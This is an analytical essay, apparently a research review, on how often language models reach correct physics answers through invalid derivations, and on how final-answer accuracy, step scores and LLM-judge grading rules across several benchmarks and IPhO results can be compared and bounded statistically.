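With this correction, even an imperfect judge could be used to estimate how common correct answers with flawed steps are among thousands of solutions, as long as the two rates stay about the same. The rates might differ between topics, since a judge that detects a missing minus sign in mechanics may overlook a missing phase shift in optics. With only 30 flawed solutions, chance alone could also move the estimate of sensitivity by about 16 percentage points in either direction.

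Researchers could get more flawed solutions by planting errors in sound ones, for example by removing both half-wave shifts from the derivation for a film on glass. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make, so researchers should report these results separately. Running the test with and without the reference answer would also be useful, because a judge may check a derivation less strictly when its answer matches the reference.

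The 800 solutions that Xu and colleagues' experts graded could provide a first estimate. Their eighteen models average about 17% final-answer accuracy, so if each model contributed equally, about 136 of the solutions have correct final answers. The experts would have to recheck the steps they graded 0.5, because that grade covers both a local slip and a missing condition.

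## How often does a correct answer rest on an invalid step?

Let $F$ be the number of flawed correct answers in a sample, and $S$ the number of correct answers with sound derivations. The rate is

$$R=\frac{F}{F+S}$$

The rate is the share of correct answers that rest on an invalid step, so it excludes wrong answers. If a model gets 60 of 100 problems right, and 6 of those 60 solutions rest on an invalid step, the rate is 10%. To calculate it, researchers have to know whether each solution has a right answer and whether its derivation is valid. Many physics studies record both but publish only separate averages.

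### Why average step scores don't give the rate

Suppose a model gets a share $A$ of its answers right. Its process score $P$ combines the average for solutions with right answers, $P_r$, and the average for solutions with wrong answers, $P_w$:

$$P=A\,P_r+(1-A)\,P_w$$

On the olympiad-level benchmark of Xu and colleagues, Grok 4.2 has $A=0.337$ and $P=0.476$. If the derivations behind its right answers were all perfect, its other solutions would average 0.21. If they averaged only 0.8, the other solutions would average 0.31. Both cases are plausible because solutions with wrong answers often start well, so we can't tell from $A$ and $P$ which is true.

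Even $P_r$ wouldn't be enough to determine how often a correct answer rests on an invalid step. Ten correct solutions with five steps each average 0.9 if every solution gets half credit on one step and full credit on the rest, in which case 100% of them have a marked-down step. They also average 0.9 if nine are perfect and the tenth gets zero on every step, in which case only 10% do.

For PhysLogic, Yu and colleagues publish separate scores for solutions with right and wrong answers. Their main measure averages 52.3 out of 100 when the answer is right and 46.0 when it is wrong. But it measures how closely a model's sentences resemble the key steps of a reference solution, so 52.3 doesn't mean that half of the steps are wrong. The measure has no threshold below which a derivation counts as invalid.

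The average credit in *PhysAlign* combines two kinds of marking. Experts mark the derivations for short-answer and calculation questions, but a script marks choice and fill-in questions by the answer alone, so a correct answer gets full credit whatever the reasoning. In *PRISM-PHYSICS*, Zhao and colleagues' program gives credit for a correct final answer and everything it depends on, so its scores can't reveal flawed reasoning behind a correct answer either.

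### A direct count on 79 difficult questions

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) report the counts needed to calculate this rate. They used physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions in many subjects. They kept only text-based questions that have one exact answer and need several steps of reasoning, and dropped some that were badly posed. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered the remaining 79 questions once, in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions.

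The final answer was right in 154 solutions, and 24 of those contained a false step. That is a rate of 15.6%.

Physicists with relevant expertise annotated 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 annotated all 237 and debated its verdicts with GPT-5.5. The paper's lead author then combined the two sets of labels and, with some help from other language models, resolved the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. The 15.6% rate therefore reflects a mix of expert and LLM judgments.

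The annotators looked for the first step containing a false claim about the problem, the physics, the mathematics or the model's earlier reasoning. Such a claim counted even if the model later corrected it or never used it. Missing derivations and plausible but unsupported claims didn't count.

This definition is broader than that of a flawed correct answer, which has to rely on its invalid step. Yeadon and colleagues also sorted the 24 solutions by what the error did to the argument, so we can calculate narrower rates:

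| Where the error was | Solutions | Share of the 154 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| In an exploratory branch, or repaired before the end | 8 | 5.2% |
| In a side claim that the answer didn't need | 7 | 4.5% |
| In a calculation, but without changing the answer | 7 | 4.5% |
| In the argument that supported the answer | 2 | 1.3% |

One repaired error occurred in a problem about the Choi rank, a number that describes a quantum channel. The model gave this rank as 1 in a special case, but several steps later it calculated the correct value, the dimension $d$, and it ended with the right formula. In another problem, about a wave that passes through a slab whose properties change with time, the error was in a side claim. The model treated the transmitted wave's wavelength as fixed, but the boundary fixes the frequency. This error affects the wave's phase, but the answer required only its amplitude.

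One of the calculation errors cancelled out. The model had to combine results from two parts of a quantum theory, and it introduced the same wrong factor, either 1 or −1, into both. The two factors multiply to 1 in either case, so the final formula was right.

The two solutions in the last row reached the correct answer by luck. Part of one problem was to say whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that the mute lowers it, but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass, and a heavier oscillator of the same stiffness vibrates more slowly.

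The other question asked how many eigenvalues of an equation lie below 14. The model claimed that all the eigenvalues except zero come in exactly equal pairs, and it counted zero and one pair, for a total of three. The eigenvalues in that pair are not equal, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so three was correct. If the threshold had been 11.82, the correct count would have been two, whereas equal pairs would have given one or three.

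### How the definition changes the rate

Counting only those last two solutions gives a rate of 1.3%. The seven calculation errors arguably count too, because an answer that depends on two cancelling mistakes rests on an invalid step. If all seven were of this kind, the rate would be 9 out of 154, or 5.8%, which is probably the closest of these figures to the true share.

The scoring rules of *PHYRD* do not penalize an error that the solver explicitly corrects. If that applied to all eight solutions in the first row of the table, and everything else still counted, the rate would be 10.4%. The rate for the same 154 solutions therefore ranges from about 1% to 16%, depending on which errors count.

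The rules can be very different in mathematics. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), human annotators check the steps of solutions with right answers, because the researchers found that current models were poor at spotting errors in them. The annotators count a solution as a false positive if it skips essential steps, but they may disregard minor errors that don't affect the answer. Yeadon and colleagues do the reverse on both points, so they would accept a bare formula from memory that the mathematics annotators would reject, and could count a harmless algebra slip as a flaw where the mathematics annotators could ignore it.

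According to Huang, language models often reach right answers through incorrect reasoning in mathematics, and this "could also occur" in physics. But a rate measured in mathematics can't be used as the rate for physics, especially when studies in the two fields count different things.

### How uncertain the count is

The 95% confidence interval for the 15.6% is about 11% to 22% if we treat the 154 solutions as independent. The real interval is probably wider, because each question has up to three solutions, which aren't quite independent of each other.

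The labels add more uncertainty. The physicists and the LLM debate disagreed about whether there was any error in roughly 36 of the 174 solutions that both had labelled (about 21%). These disagreements were concentrated among the correct answers with a false step. The author's own judgement set the label for 16 of those 24 answers, compared with 26 of the other 213 solutions. If ten of the 154 correct answers were relabelled in the same direction, the rate would fall to 9% or rise to 22%.

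Some errors may also have gone unnoticed. The reference answer was available when the labels were set, which Yeadon and colleagues warn could make subtle errors easier to miss in a solution with the right answer. GPT-5.5 also took part in the debate about its own solutions.

Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had a wrong or unphysical reference answer. They corrected the answers to 14 of the 79 questions they used. Without those corrections, a flawed solution that reached the benchmark's wrong answer would have counted as a correct answer with an invalid step, and a sound solution would have counted as wrong.

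### A lower bound from two totals

Some researchers publish the share of right answers, $A$, and the share of solutions in which every step is correct, $V$, without saying how far the two groups overlap. That is enough for a lower bound. A correct answer with a sound derivation belongs to both groups, so there can't be more of these than $V$. The remaining correct answers must have a faulty step:

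$$\text{share of flawed correct answers}\ge A-V, \qquad R\ge\frac{A-V}{A}$$

The bound is exact if every solution without an error also has the right answer. This was true of the solutions that Yeadon and colleagues graded, since all 83 with a wrong answer contained an error. There were 154 solutions with the right answer and 130 without an error, and the difference of 24 matches their direct count of solutions with a right answer and an error.

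Xu and colleagues report that 33.7% of Grok 4.2's final answers are right and that it "fully completes" 21.8% of the problems. The difference is 11.9 percentage points, or 35% of its correct answers. They also report that Grok fully completes roughly 30% more problems than Claude Opus 4.6, which puts Claude at about 17%. Claude gets 28.1% of its answers right, so its bound would be about 40% of its correct answers.

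These figures depend on what "fully completes" means, which the paper doesn't define. The phrase comes just after a definition of the first error as the earliest step graded below 1, so it most naturally means that the solution has no such step. For example, all six of Claude's steps got 1 in problem 4270, on antiproton production in a particle accelerator. The phrase may also require a right answer, in which case the subtraction gives the judges' actual rate rather than a lower bound. It can't simply mean that the model answered every part of the question, because a multi-part problem counts as right only if every part is right, so the figure would then have to be at least 33.7%.

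The 33.7% also doesn't match Grok's published accuracy by subject, which is 34.0% in mechanics, 26.6% in electromagnetism, 33.0% in modern physics, 35.4% in thermodynamics and 25.4% in optics. Weighting these by the number of problems in each subject gives 31.6%. If that is the right total, the difference falls to 9.8 points and the bound to 31%.

### Why the bound may overstate invalid reasoning

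LLM judges assigned the step grades used to calculate the 21.8%. A step can get 0.5 merely because an explanation is missing, as in problem 5801. One such grade removes a solution from $V$, but the solution can still be in $A$.

The rules for answers and steps also differ. The judges accept any mathematically equivalent formula as a correct answer, simplified or not. But Xu and colleagues list the simplification of the final result among the typical faults in solutions that lose credit only at the last step. A judge could therefore accept an unsimplified answer and still take half a mark off the step that produced it.

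Even rare grading mistakes add up, because one is enough to spoil a perfect record. Suppose that every correct answer has a sound five-step derivation, and that the judge wrongly marks down a share $q$ of the steps, independently of one another. The share of solutions that appear flawed is

$$1-(1-q)^5$$

This reaches 35% when $q$ is 8%. If a solution needed full marks from all three judges, and their mistakes were independent, a $q$ of about 3% per judge would be enough. Xu and colleagues don't say how they combined the judges' grades for this figure.

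Their comparison with human experts can't rule out mistakes on this scale. If 8% of the steps wrongly received a score of 0.5, the average process score would fall by 0.04, which is less than the mean absolute error in their test (0.06 to 0.13, depending on the subject). So the 35% could in principle come entirely from strict or mistaken grading.

The true number of flawed correct answers could also be higher than $A-V$, because judges overlook some invalid steps and some solutions with perfect grades may have wrong answers. Xu and colleagues could replace the bound with a count, since their judges gave each solution both an answer verdict and step grades. A physicist would still have to check which marked-down steps are invalid.

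### Other figures from LLM judges

Scaria, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Physics Reasoning in Small Language Models*, publish the same two totals for small models, which can run on ordinary computers. The models answered 1,306 questions from a high-school physics textbook. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer was right and whether the reasoning was fully correct, partly correct or incorrect. The last column applies the lower bound to three of the models:

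| Model | Right answers | Fully correct reasoning | Lower bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 84.68% | 38.25% | 55% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning 3.8B | 77.18% | 30.47% | 61% |
| Phi 4 3.8B | 50.61% | 11.22% | 78% |

The figures for Qwen 3 can't all be right, however. Scaria and colleagues also give each model a weighted score, with 2 points for fully correct reasoning and 1 for partly correct reasoning, as a percentage of the maximum. If 38.25% of Qwen's solutions were fully correct and all the rest were partly correct, its weighted score would be

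$$38.25+\frac{61.75}{2}\approx 69.1\%$$

The published score is 84.99%, which is higher than that maximum. A score that high would require fully correct reasoning in at least 70% of the solutions. The lower bound would then be at most 17% instead of 55%, and it could be zero. The published numbers don't show which figure is wrong, so the 55% isn't safe to use.

Scaria and colleagues checked about 185 questions by hand, but their description of the check gives no agreement rate. They also found that on multiple-choice questions, the models often picked the option closest to the result they had derived. For example, if the true value was 10 m/s and the options were 5, 10, 20 and 40 m/s, a model that mistakenly derived 9 m/s would still choose correctly by picking the closest option. Multiple-choice questions can therefore hide errors that an open question would expose.

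We can't compare the bounds in the table directly with Grok's 35%, because the two studies used different models, problems and grading rules.

### What a clean record proves

Sometimes a physicist finds no flaws at all. All fifteen of the solutions by Huang's Gemini agent to the 2025 International Physics Olympiad theory exam got full marks. But if a share $R$ of correct answers is flawed, the chance of finding none among $n$ independent ones is $(1-R)^n$. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of $R$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

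$$R_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n=15$ this is 18%. A common shortcut, $3/n$, gives 20%. The limit falls slowly as the sample grows:

| Correct answers checked, none flawed | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A model with the 15.6% rate that Yeadon and colleagues found would produce fifteen clean solutions in a row about 8% of the time, and one with a 5.8% rate would do so about 41% of the time. Fifteen solutions are therefore too few to distinguish a model that occasionally reaches a right answer by invalid steps from one that never does.

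Huang's fifteen solutions also cover only three problems, with five runs of each. An agent that handles a problem correctly once is likely to do so again, so repeated runs add less information than new problems would. If the five runs on each problem always succeeded or failed together, the effective sample size would be three and the upper limit would be 63%. The true limit is between 18% and 63%.

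These solutions are long, however, with at least nine sub-problems per problem and at least 27 different ones in the exam. If we treat those as independent and ignore the repeated runs, the upper limit for a single sub-problem is about 11%. This figure is fairer to compare with rates for short questions, although sub-problems that build on one another aren't fully independent either.

A solution can also get full marks despite an invalid step, because a false statement that no criterion covers may not lose any marks. The record reflects the performance of the whole agent, not just the model.

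## What does accuracy from final answers alone tell us?

Grading only final answers gives credit for right answers with invalid derivations but none for good work that ends in a wrong answer, so the resulting accuracy can be too high or too low, depending on what we want to measure.

### Right answers, marks and valid solutions

Three quantities are easy to confuse. Let $A$ be the share of problems with a right final answer, $M$ the share of available exam marks the model earns, and $V$ the share of problems it solves by a valid derivation. Someone who only needs the result cares about $A$, someone comparing the model with students who received partial credit needs $M$, and someone who wants to build on the derivation needs $V$.

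Suppose a model sits a constructed exam of ten problems, each worth 10 points:

| Problems | Final answer | Derivation | Points each under the marking scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Right | Valid and complete | 10 |
| 1 | Right | Valid, but skips steps that the scheme lists | 6 |
| 1 | Right | Contains an invalid step | 5 |
| 4 | Wrong | Partly correct | 5 |

The model gets six answers right, so $A$ is 60%. It earns $40+6+5+20=71$ points, so $M$ is 71%. Five of its solutions are valid, so $V$ is 50%. Final-answer accuracy therefore underestimates the exam mark by 11 percentage points and overestimates the share of valid solutions by 10.

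$M$ isn't always higher than $A$. If solutions with right answers earn an average share $m_r$ of their marks, and those with wrong answers earn $m_w$, then

$$M-A=(1-A)\,m_w-A\,(1-m_r)$$

In the example this is $0.4\times0.5-0.6\times0.15=0.11$. If the four wrong solutions had earned nothing, $M$ would have been 51%, below $A$.

The first term is largest for weak models, which have the most wrong answers to earn partial credit on. Process scores, which are similar to marks, show this pattern. On the olympiad-level benchmark of Xu and colleagues, LLaMA 3.1 70B's process score is 2.7 times its final-answer accuracy (20.2 against 7.5). The ratio is 1.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.3 (65.2 against 48.5) for the human baseline, which keeps the best of two or three trained students' attempts at each problem. Claude therefore reaches 58% of the human baseline's final-answer accuracy but 76% of its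 process score.

$V$ can't be higher than $A$ as long as the reference answers are right and complete. One of Xu and colleagues' sample problems shows how this can fail. The solver has to model the slow sloshing of a long lake of length $L$ and depth $h$, whose flat surface tilts back and forth. The reference solution derives the period

$$T=\frac{\pi L}{\sqrt{3gh}}$$

and then multiplies it by 1.15, because the measurements in the problem are about 15% longer. For Lake Vättern in Sweden, the formula gives 2.8 hours and the corrected version gives 3.2. A solver who derived the formula perfectly but left out the correction would fall outside the 5% tolerance and get no credit for the answer.

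### When a right answer always earns full marks

For each problem, Yu and colleagues use the higher of the answer score and the step score. On the constructed exam, this rule gives the model 80 points instead of 71. Of the 9 extra points, 4 go to the terse solution, which arguably deserved them, and 5 to the solution with the invalid step.

Those 5 points are the kind of inflation Huang objects to. He doesn't estimate how often models reach right physics answers by invalid reasoning, so his argument shows the direction of the error but not its size.

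The 4 points support the rule. Under a marking scheme, a solver can lose marks for a terse or unusual solution, as o1-preview did on some of its correct Doppler answers in the German olympiad study. An LLM judge may also misread a criterion, which makes the problem worse. Taking the maximum prevents all of these errors from lowering the score of a correct answer.

The human marks that Yu and colleagues collected for IPhO 2024 give the rule weak support. Experts marked two models on each of the exam's six parts, and none of the twelve marks was lower than the total points for the answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had accepted in that part. If the experts had often taken points off right answers, some marks should have been below that total. But partial credit for wrong answers in the same part could hide such deductions.

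We can roughly estimate the inflation. If right answers bring in $X$ points, a share $R$ of the solutions behind them is flawed, and a flawed solution deserves a fraction $c$ of its marks, then the rule adds $XR(1-c)$ points. With $X=15$, $c=0.5$, and the rates of 5.8% and 15.6% from Yeadon and colleagues' questions, the inflation is 0.4 to 1.2 points, though those rates may not apply to olympiad papers. That wouldn't change most medals, but it could matter for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which in its reasoning mode scored 20.2 on IPhO 2025, half a point above the gold cutoff.

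The rule also measures different things on different exams. Six of the thirteen exams have no official marking scheme, so their results depend on final answers alone. A good derivation with a wrong answer earns nothing on those six exams but earns partial credit on the IPhO. A medal count over all thirteen exams therefore mixes two kinds of scoring.

A better rule would give full marks for a right answer unless the grader finds an invalid step, in which case it would use the step score. The model in the example would then earn $40+10+5+20=75$ points. Huang's marking comes close to this, since he forgives minor gaps and accepts unusual methods but reads the derivation. The rule requires a grader who can reliably find an invalid step behind a right answer, and no study has shown that an LLM judge can do this on olympiad physics. With an unreliable judge, taking the maximum is a reasonable choice,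 but Yu and colleagues overstate the case when they call their grading "fully aligned with human examiners".

### Which model is best depends on the measure

On Xu and colleagues' benchmark, Grok 4.2 leads on final answers (33.7% against 28.1%), while Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three judges, leads on process (49.6 against 47.6). Grok gets more answers right in all five subjects, so its lead on final answers doesn't depend on the mix of subjects.

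Claude also seems to get some answers wrong because of poor calculation. In 7.8% of cases, the highest figure for any model, it failed only at the last step, usually through an error in substitution, a sign or the final simplification. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 7.8% is a share of all problems or of failures.

In a separate test on 400 problems, Xu and colleagues let two models run Python code. Claude's final-answer accuracy rose by 15.0 percentage points and its process score by 9.3. GPT-4o, which ran code on fewer than half of the problems, gained only 3.5 and 1.0 points, respectively.

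Claude's 15-point gain fits the earlier breakdown of its wrong answers. Algebraic and numerical mistakes made up 24% of them, and 72% of its answers were wrong, so such mistakes lowered its score by about 17 points. The 400 problems had a larger share of numerical answers and equations than the full benchmark, so the gain would probably be smaller there. Still, 15 points is far more than Grok's lead of 5.6. The test didn't include Grok, so we don't know which model would score higher with tools.

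The other models mostly rank similarly on the two measures. I calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of all eighteen models from the published scores, and it is about 0.97. The same five models are in the top five on both. Kimi K2 Thinking changes rank the most, from joint sixth on answers to tenth on process.

For *PRISM-PHYSICS*, Zhao and colleagues report both measures by difficulty. These are the percentages for some of the models, which saw only the text of each problem:

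| Model | Easy, answers | Easy, steps | Hard, answers | Hard, steps | All, answers | All, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 37.7 | 58.4 | 22.0 | 50.3 | 29.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5-mini (high effort) | 34.8 | 56.8 | 17.1 | 38.5 | 26.0 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.4 | 49.4 | 18.7 | 34.6 | 24.0 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.4 | 48.4 | 15.6 | 34.0 | 23.4 | 41.4 |
| Grok 4 | 30.6 | 52.5 | 14.9 | 41.0 | 23.3 | 47.3 |
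| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.4 | 48.7 | 15.9 | 37.2 | 23.2 | 43.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7 | 38.9 | 9.2 | 20.9 | 16.5 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.5 | 40.8 | 4.3 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 21.7 | 33.7 | 3.1 | 9.5 | 11.8 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.3 | 35.2 | 3.1 | 13.5 | 11.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.8 | 36.5 | 3.1 | 19.1 | 10.1 | 27.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores slightly higher than Grok 4 on final answers but much lower on steps. The percentages imply about 1,342 problems, so the four models from Gemini 2.5 Pro to DeepSeek-R1 are within ten correct answers of one another. They are effectively tied on final answers, and only their step scores separate them.

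The graph of formulas gives full credit whenever the final answer is right, so any difference in step scores that the answers don't explain must come from problems the models got wrong. If $P$ is the step score and $A$ is the fraction of final answers that are right, the average step score on those problems is $(P-A)/(1-A)$, which is 23% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31% for Grok 4. Grok may get further before it fails, or it may write down more of the formulas the program checks for. When the models also received the figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook Grok 4 on steps as well, with 50.5% against 48.4%.

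The last three rows show another limit of final answers. On the hard problems, Qwen3 235B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o mini each got 12 of 391 answers right, but their step scores were 9.5%, 13.5% and 19.1%. When almost every answer is wrong, final-answer accuracy can't distinguish a model that gets some steps right from one that gets none right.

### Comparing scores on IPhO 2025

Huang lists scores between 70% and 100% on the IPhO 2025 theory exam, but different graders gave them under different rules. They are also among the highest published scores. GPT-4o, for example, got only 10.2 points in the test by Yu and colleagues. The table adds the medallists' mark for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *ScienceArena* to Huang's list. PhysicsMinions is an agent made of several cooperating models. P1 is an open, text-only model trained on physics problems, and P1-VL is a related model that can also read figures.

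| System | Points out of 30 | Grader | What earns points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0 | The agent's author | Steps in the corrected official scheme |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 26.3 | Gemini | Correct answers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.1 | Two gold medallists | Work on each part |
| Physics Supernova | 23.5 | Human experts | Steps in the official scheme |
| P1 with PhysicsMinions | 23.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Larger of answer and step score |
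| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Larger of answer and step score |
| P1-VL with PhysicsMinions | 22.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Larger of answer and step score |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with PhysicsMinions | 21.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Larger of answer and step score |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4 | Human experts | Steps in the official scheme |
| P1 | 21.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Larger of answer and step score |
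| P1-VL | 21.0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Larger of answer and step score |

Gemini 2.5 Pro appears three times, with scores that differ by up to 2.7 points. Most systems in the table are closer together than that, so their order means little unless the same team graded them the same way. The score from the maximum rule lies between the two from human graders. Any inflation from the rule was too small to distinguish from the other differences between the studies.

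The six scores that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave as judge are the largest group we can compare. They suggest that PhysicsMinions adds 2.0 points to P1's score and 1.1 to P1-VL's. PhysicsMinions also seems to add 1.3 points to Gemini 2.5 Flash's own score of 20.2, although in that case the model was grading its own solutions. The two scores from Physics Supernova's graders are also comparable with each other.

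Physics Supernova and P1 with PhysicsMinions are only 0.3 points apart, and we can't say which did better. Their order can depend on the total used to calculate the percentages. Yu and colleagues leave out 0.6 points for drawings, so their models could earn at most 29.4, while Huang divides every score by 30. If the P1 team used the same shortened exam, P1 with PhysicsMinions scored 78.9% instead of 77.3%, which would put it ahead of Physics Supernova's 78.3%. Huang also lists 72.7% and 84% for the P1-VL paper, but neither matches the points he gives for it elsewhere, so they aren't safe to use.

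Gemini 3 Deep Think's score is the hardest to interpret because Google says only that a Gemini model judged "answer correctness" with the help of reference solutions. A human marker might have given the same work more than 26.3 points if wrong answers earned nothing, or fewer if some right answers had bad derivations.

The agent with full marks got every final answer right, so it would also get 30 points from answers alone or from the maximum rule. Its lead therefore doesn't depend on generous marking of steps, though it may depend on what was in the model's training data. Huang considers the risk from training data equally high for Deep Think, which probably uses the same underlying model.

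### When final answers are enough

Final-answer grading takes little work because a program can compare most answers and call an LLM judge only when the comparison fails. It also depends less on the grader's judgment. When Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o checked only the final answers in the two IPhO 2024 attempts, their totals differed by 0.4 and 1.2 points. When they graded the steps of the same attempts, their totals differed by 5.7 and 4.0 points. Huang distrusts LLM judges on derivations but accepts that they are good at checking final answers.

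Final answers can also be enough to compare two models. When Flash checked only the final answers, both models' totals were about 6 points below the human marks, so the gap between them hardly changed (6.5 points instead of 6.1). When GPT-4o did the checking, the gap was 8.1. But answer-only totals aren't suitable for deciding medals. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have dropped from gold to silver, because it would have lost the partial credit that the students kept.

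Whether a right answer is good evidence of a valid derivation depends on how easily a solver can reach it without one. Let $g$ be the chance that an attempt without a valid derivation still ends in the right answer, and assume that every valid derivation does. Then

$$A=V+(1-V)\,g, \qquad R=\frac{(1-V)\,g}{A}$$

where $R$ is again the share of right answers that are flawed. The table gives $R$ for three values of each:

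| Chance of a right answer without a valid derivation | $V=10\%$ | $V=50\%$ | $V=90\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in blind guessing among five options | 64% | 17% | 2% |
| 5% | 31% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 8% | 1% | 0.1% |

Even when guessing is fairly easy, most of a strong model's correct answers come from valid reasoning, but most of a weak model's don't, because it makes many more invalid attempts. The same problem arises when a strong model attempts problems that are too hard for it, so correct final answers are the least reliable evidence of valid reasoning at the limit of a model's ability.

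The chance $g$ is small when the answer is an unfamiliar formula with several variables or a number that the solver can't estimate. It is large for yes-or-no questions, textbook results and formulas that dimensional analysis almost determines. It can even be 1 when the question contains the answer, because a solver could pass a check of the final answer by copying it. For example, one of Xu and colleagues' problems asks for a proof that the peak energy density of black-body radiation is proportional to the fifth power of the temperature. Claude Opus 4.6 still failed this problem, because it confused the peak with the total energy density and concluded that the power was four.

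Benchmark builders can make guessing harder by requiring several results at once. Another of their problems asks whether each of two countries could launch a satellite that always stays within its own airspace. Random guessing would get both answers right a quarter of the time. But the solver must also calculate an orbit's eccentricity and how long a rocket can hold a satellite in position, and the problem counts as right only if every part is right. However, this means that one slip in a long problem loses all the credit, which widens the gap between $A$ and $M$.

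A benchmark that reports final-answer accuracy should also include an estimate of how many right answers are flawed. Physicists need to grade only a sample of the right answers, since $V=A(1-R)$ and $R$ concerns only those. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right, and physicists check a random 200 of these and find that 20 rest on an invalid step. Then $R$ is 10%, give or take 4 points, and $V$ is between about 51% and 57%. The physicists should say what they counted as an invalid step, because $R$ depends heavily on the definition.

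Researchers who also grade steps should publish the answer score and the step score separately for each solution, along with the grader's name and the maximum marks. Yu and colleagues calculate both scores before taking the larger, so they could do this without new grading. Other researchers could then find the solutions with full marks for the answer and low marks for the steps, and ask a physicist to read those first.
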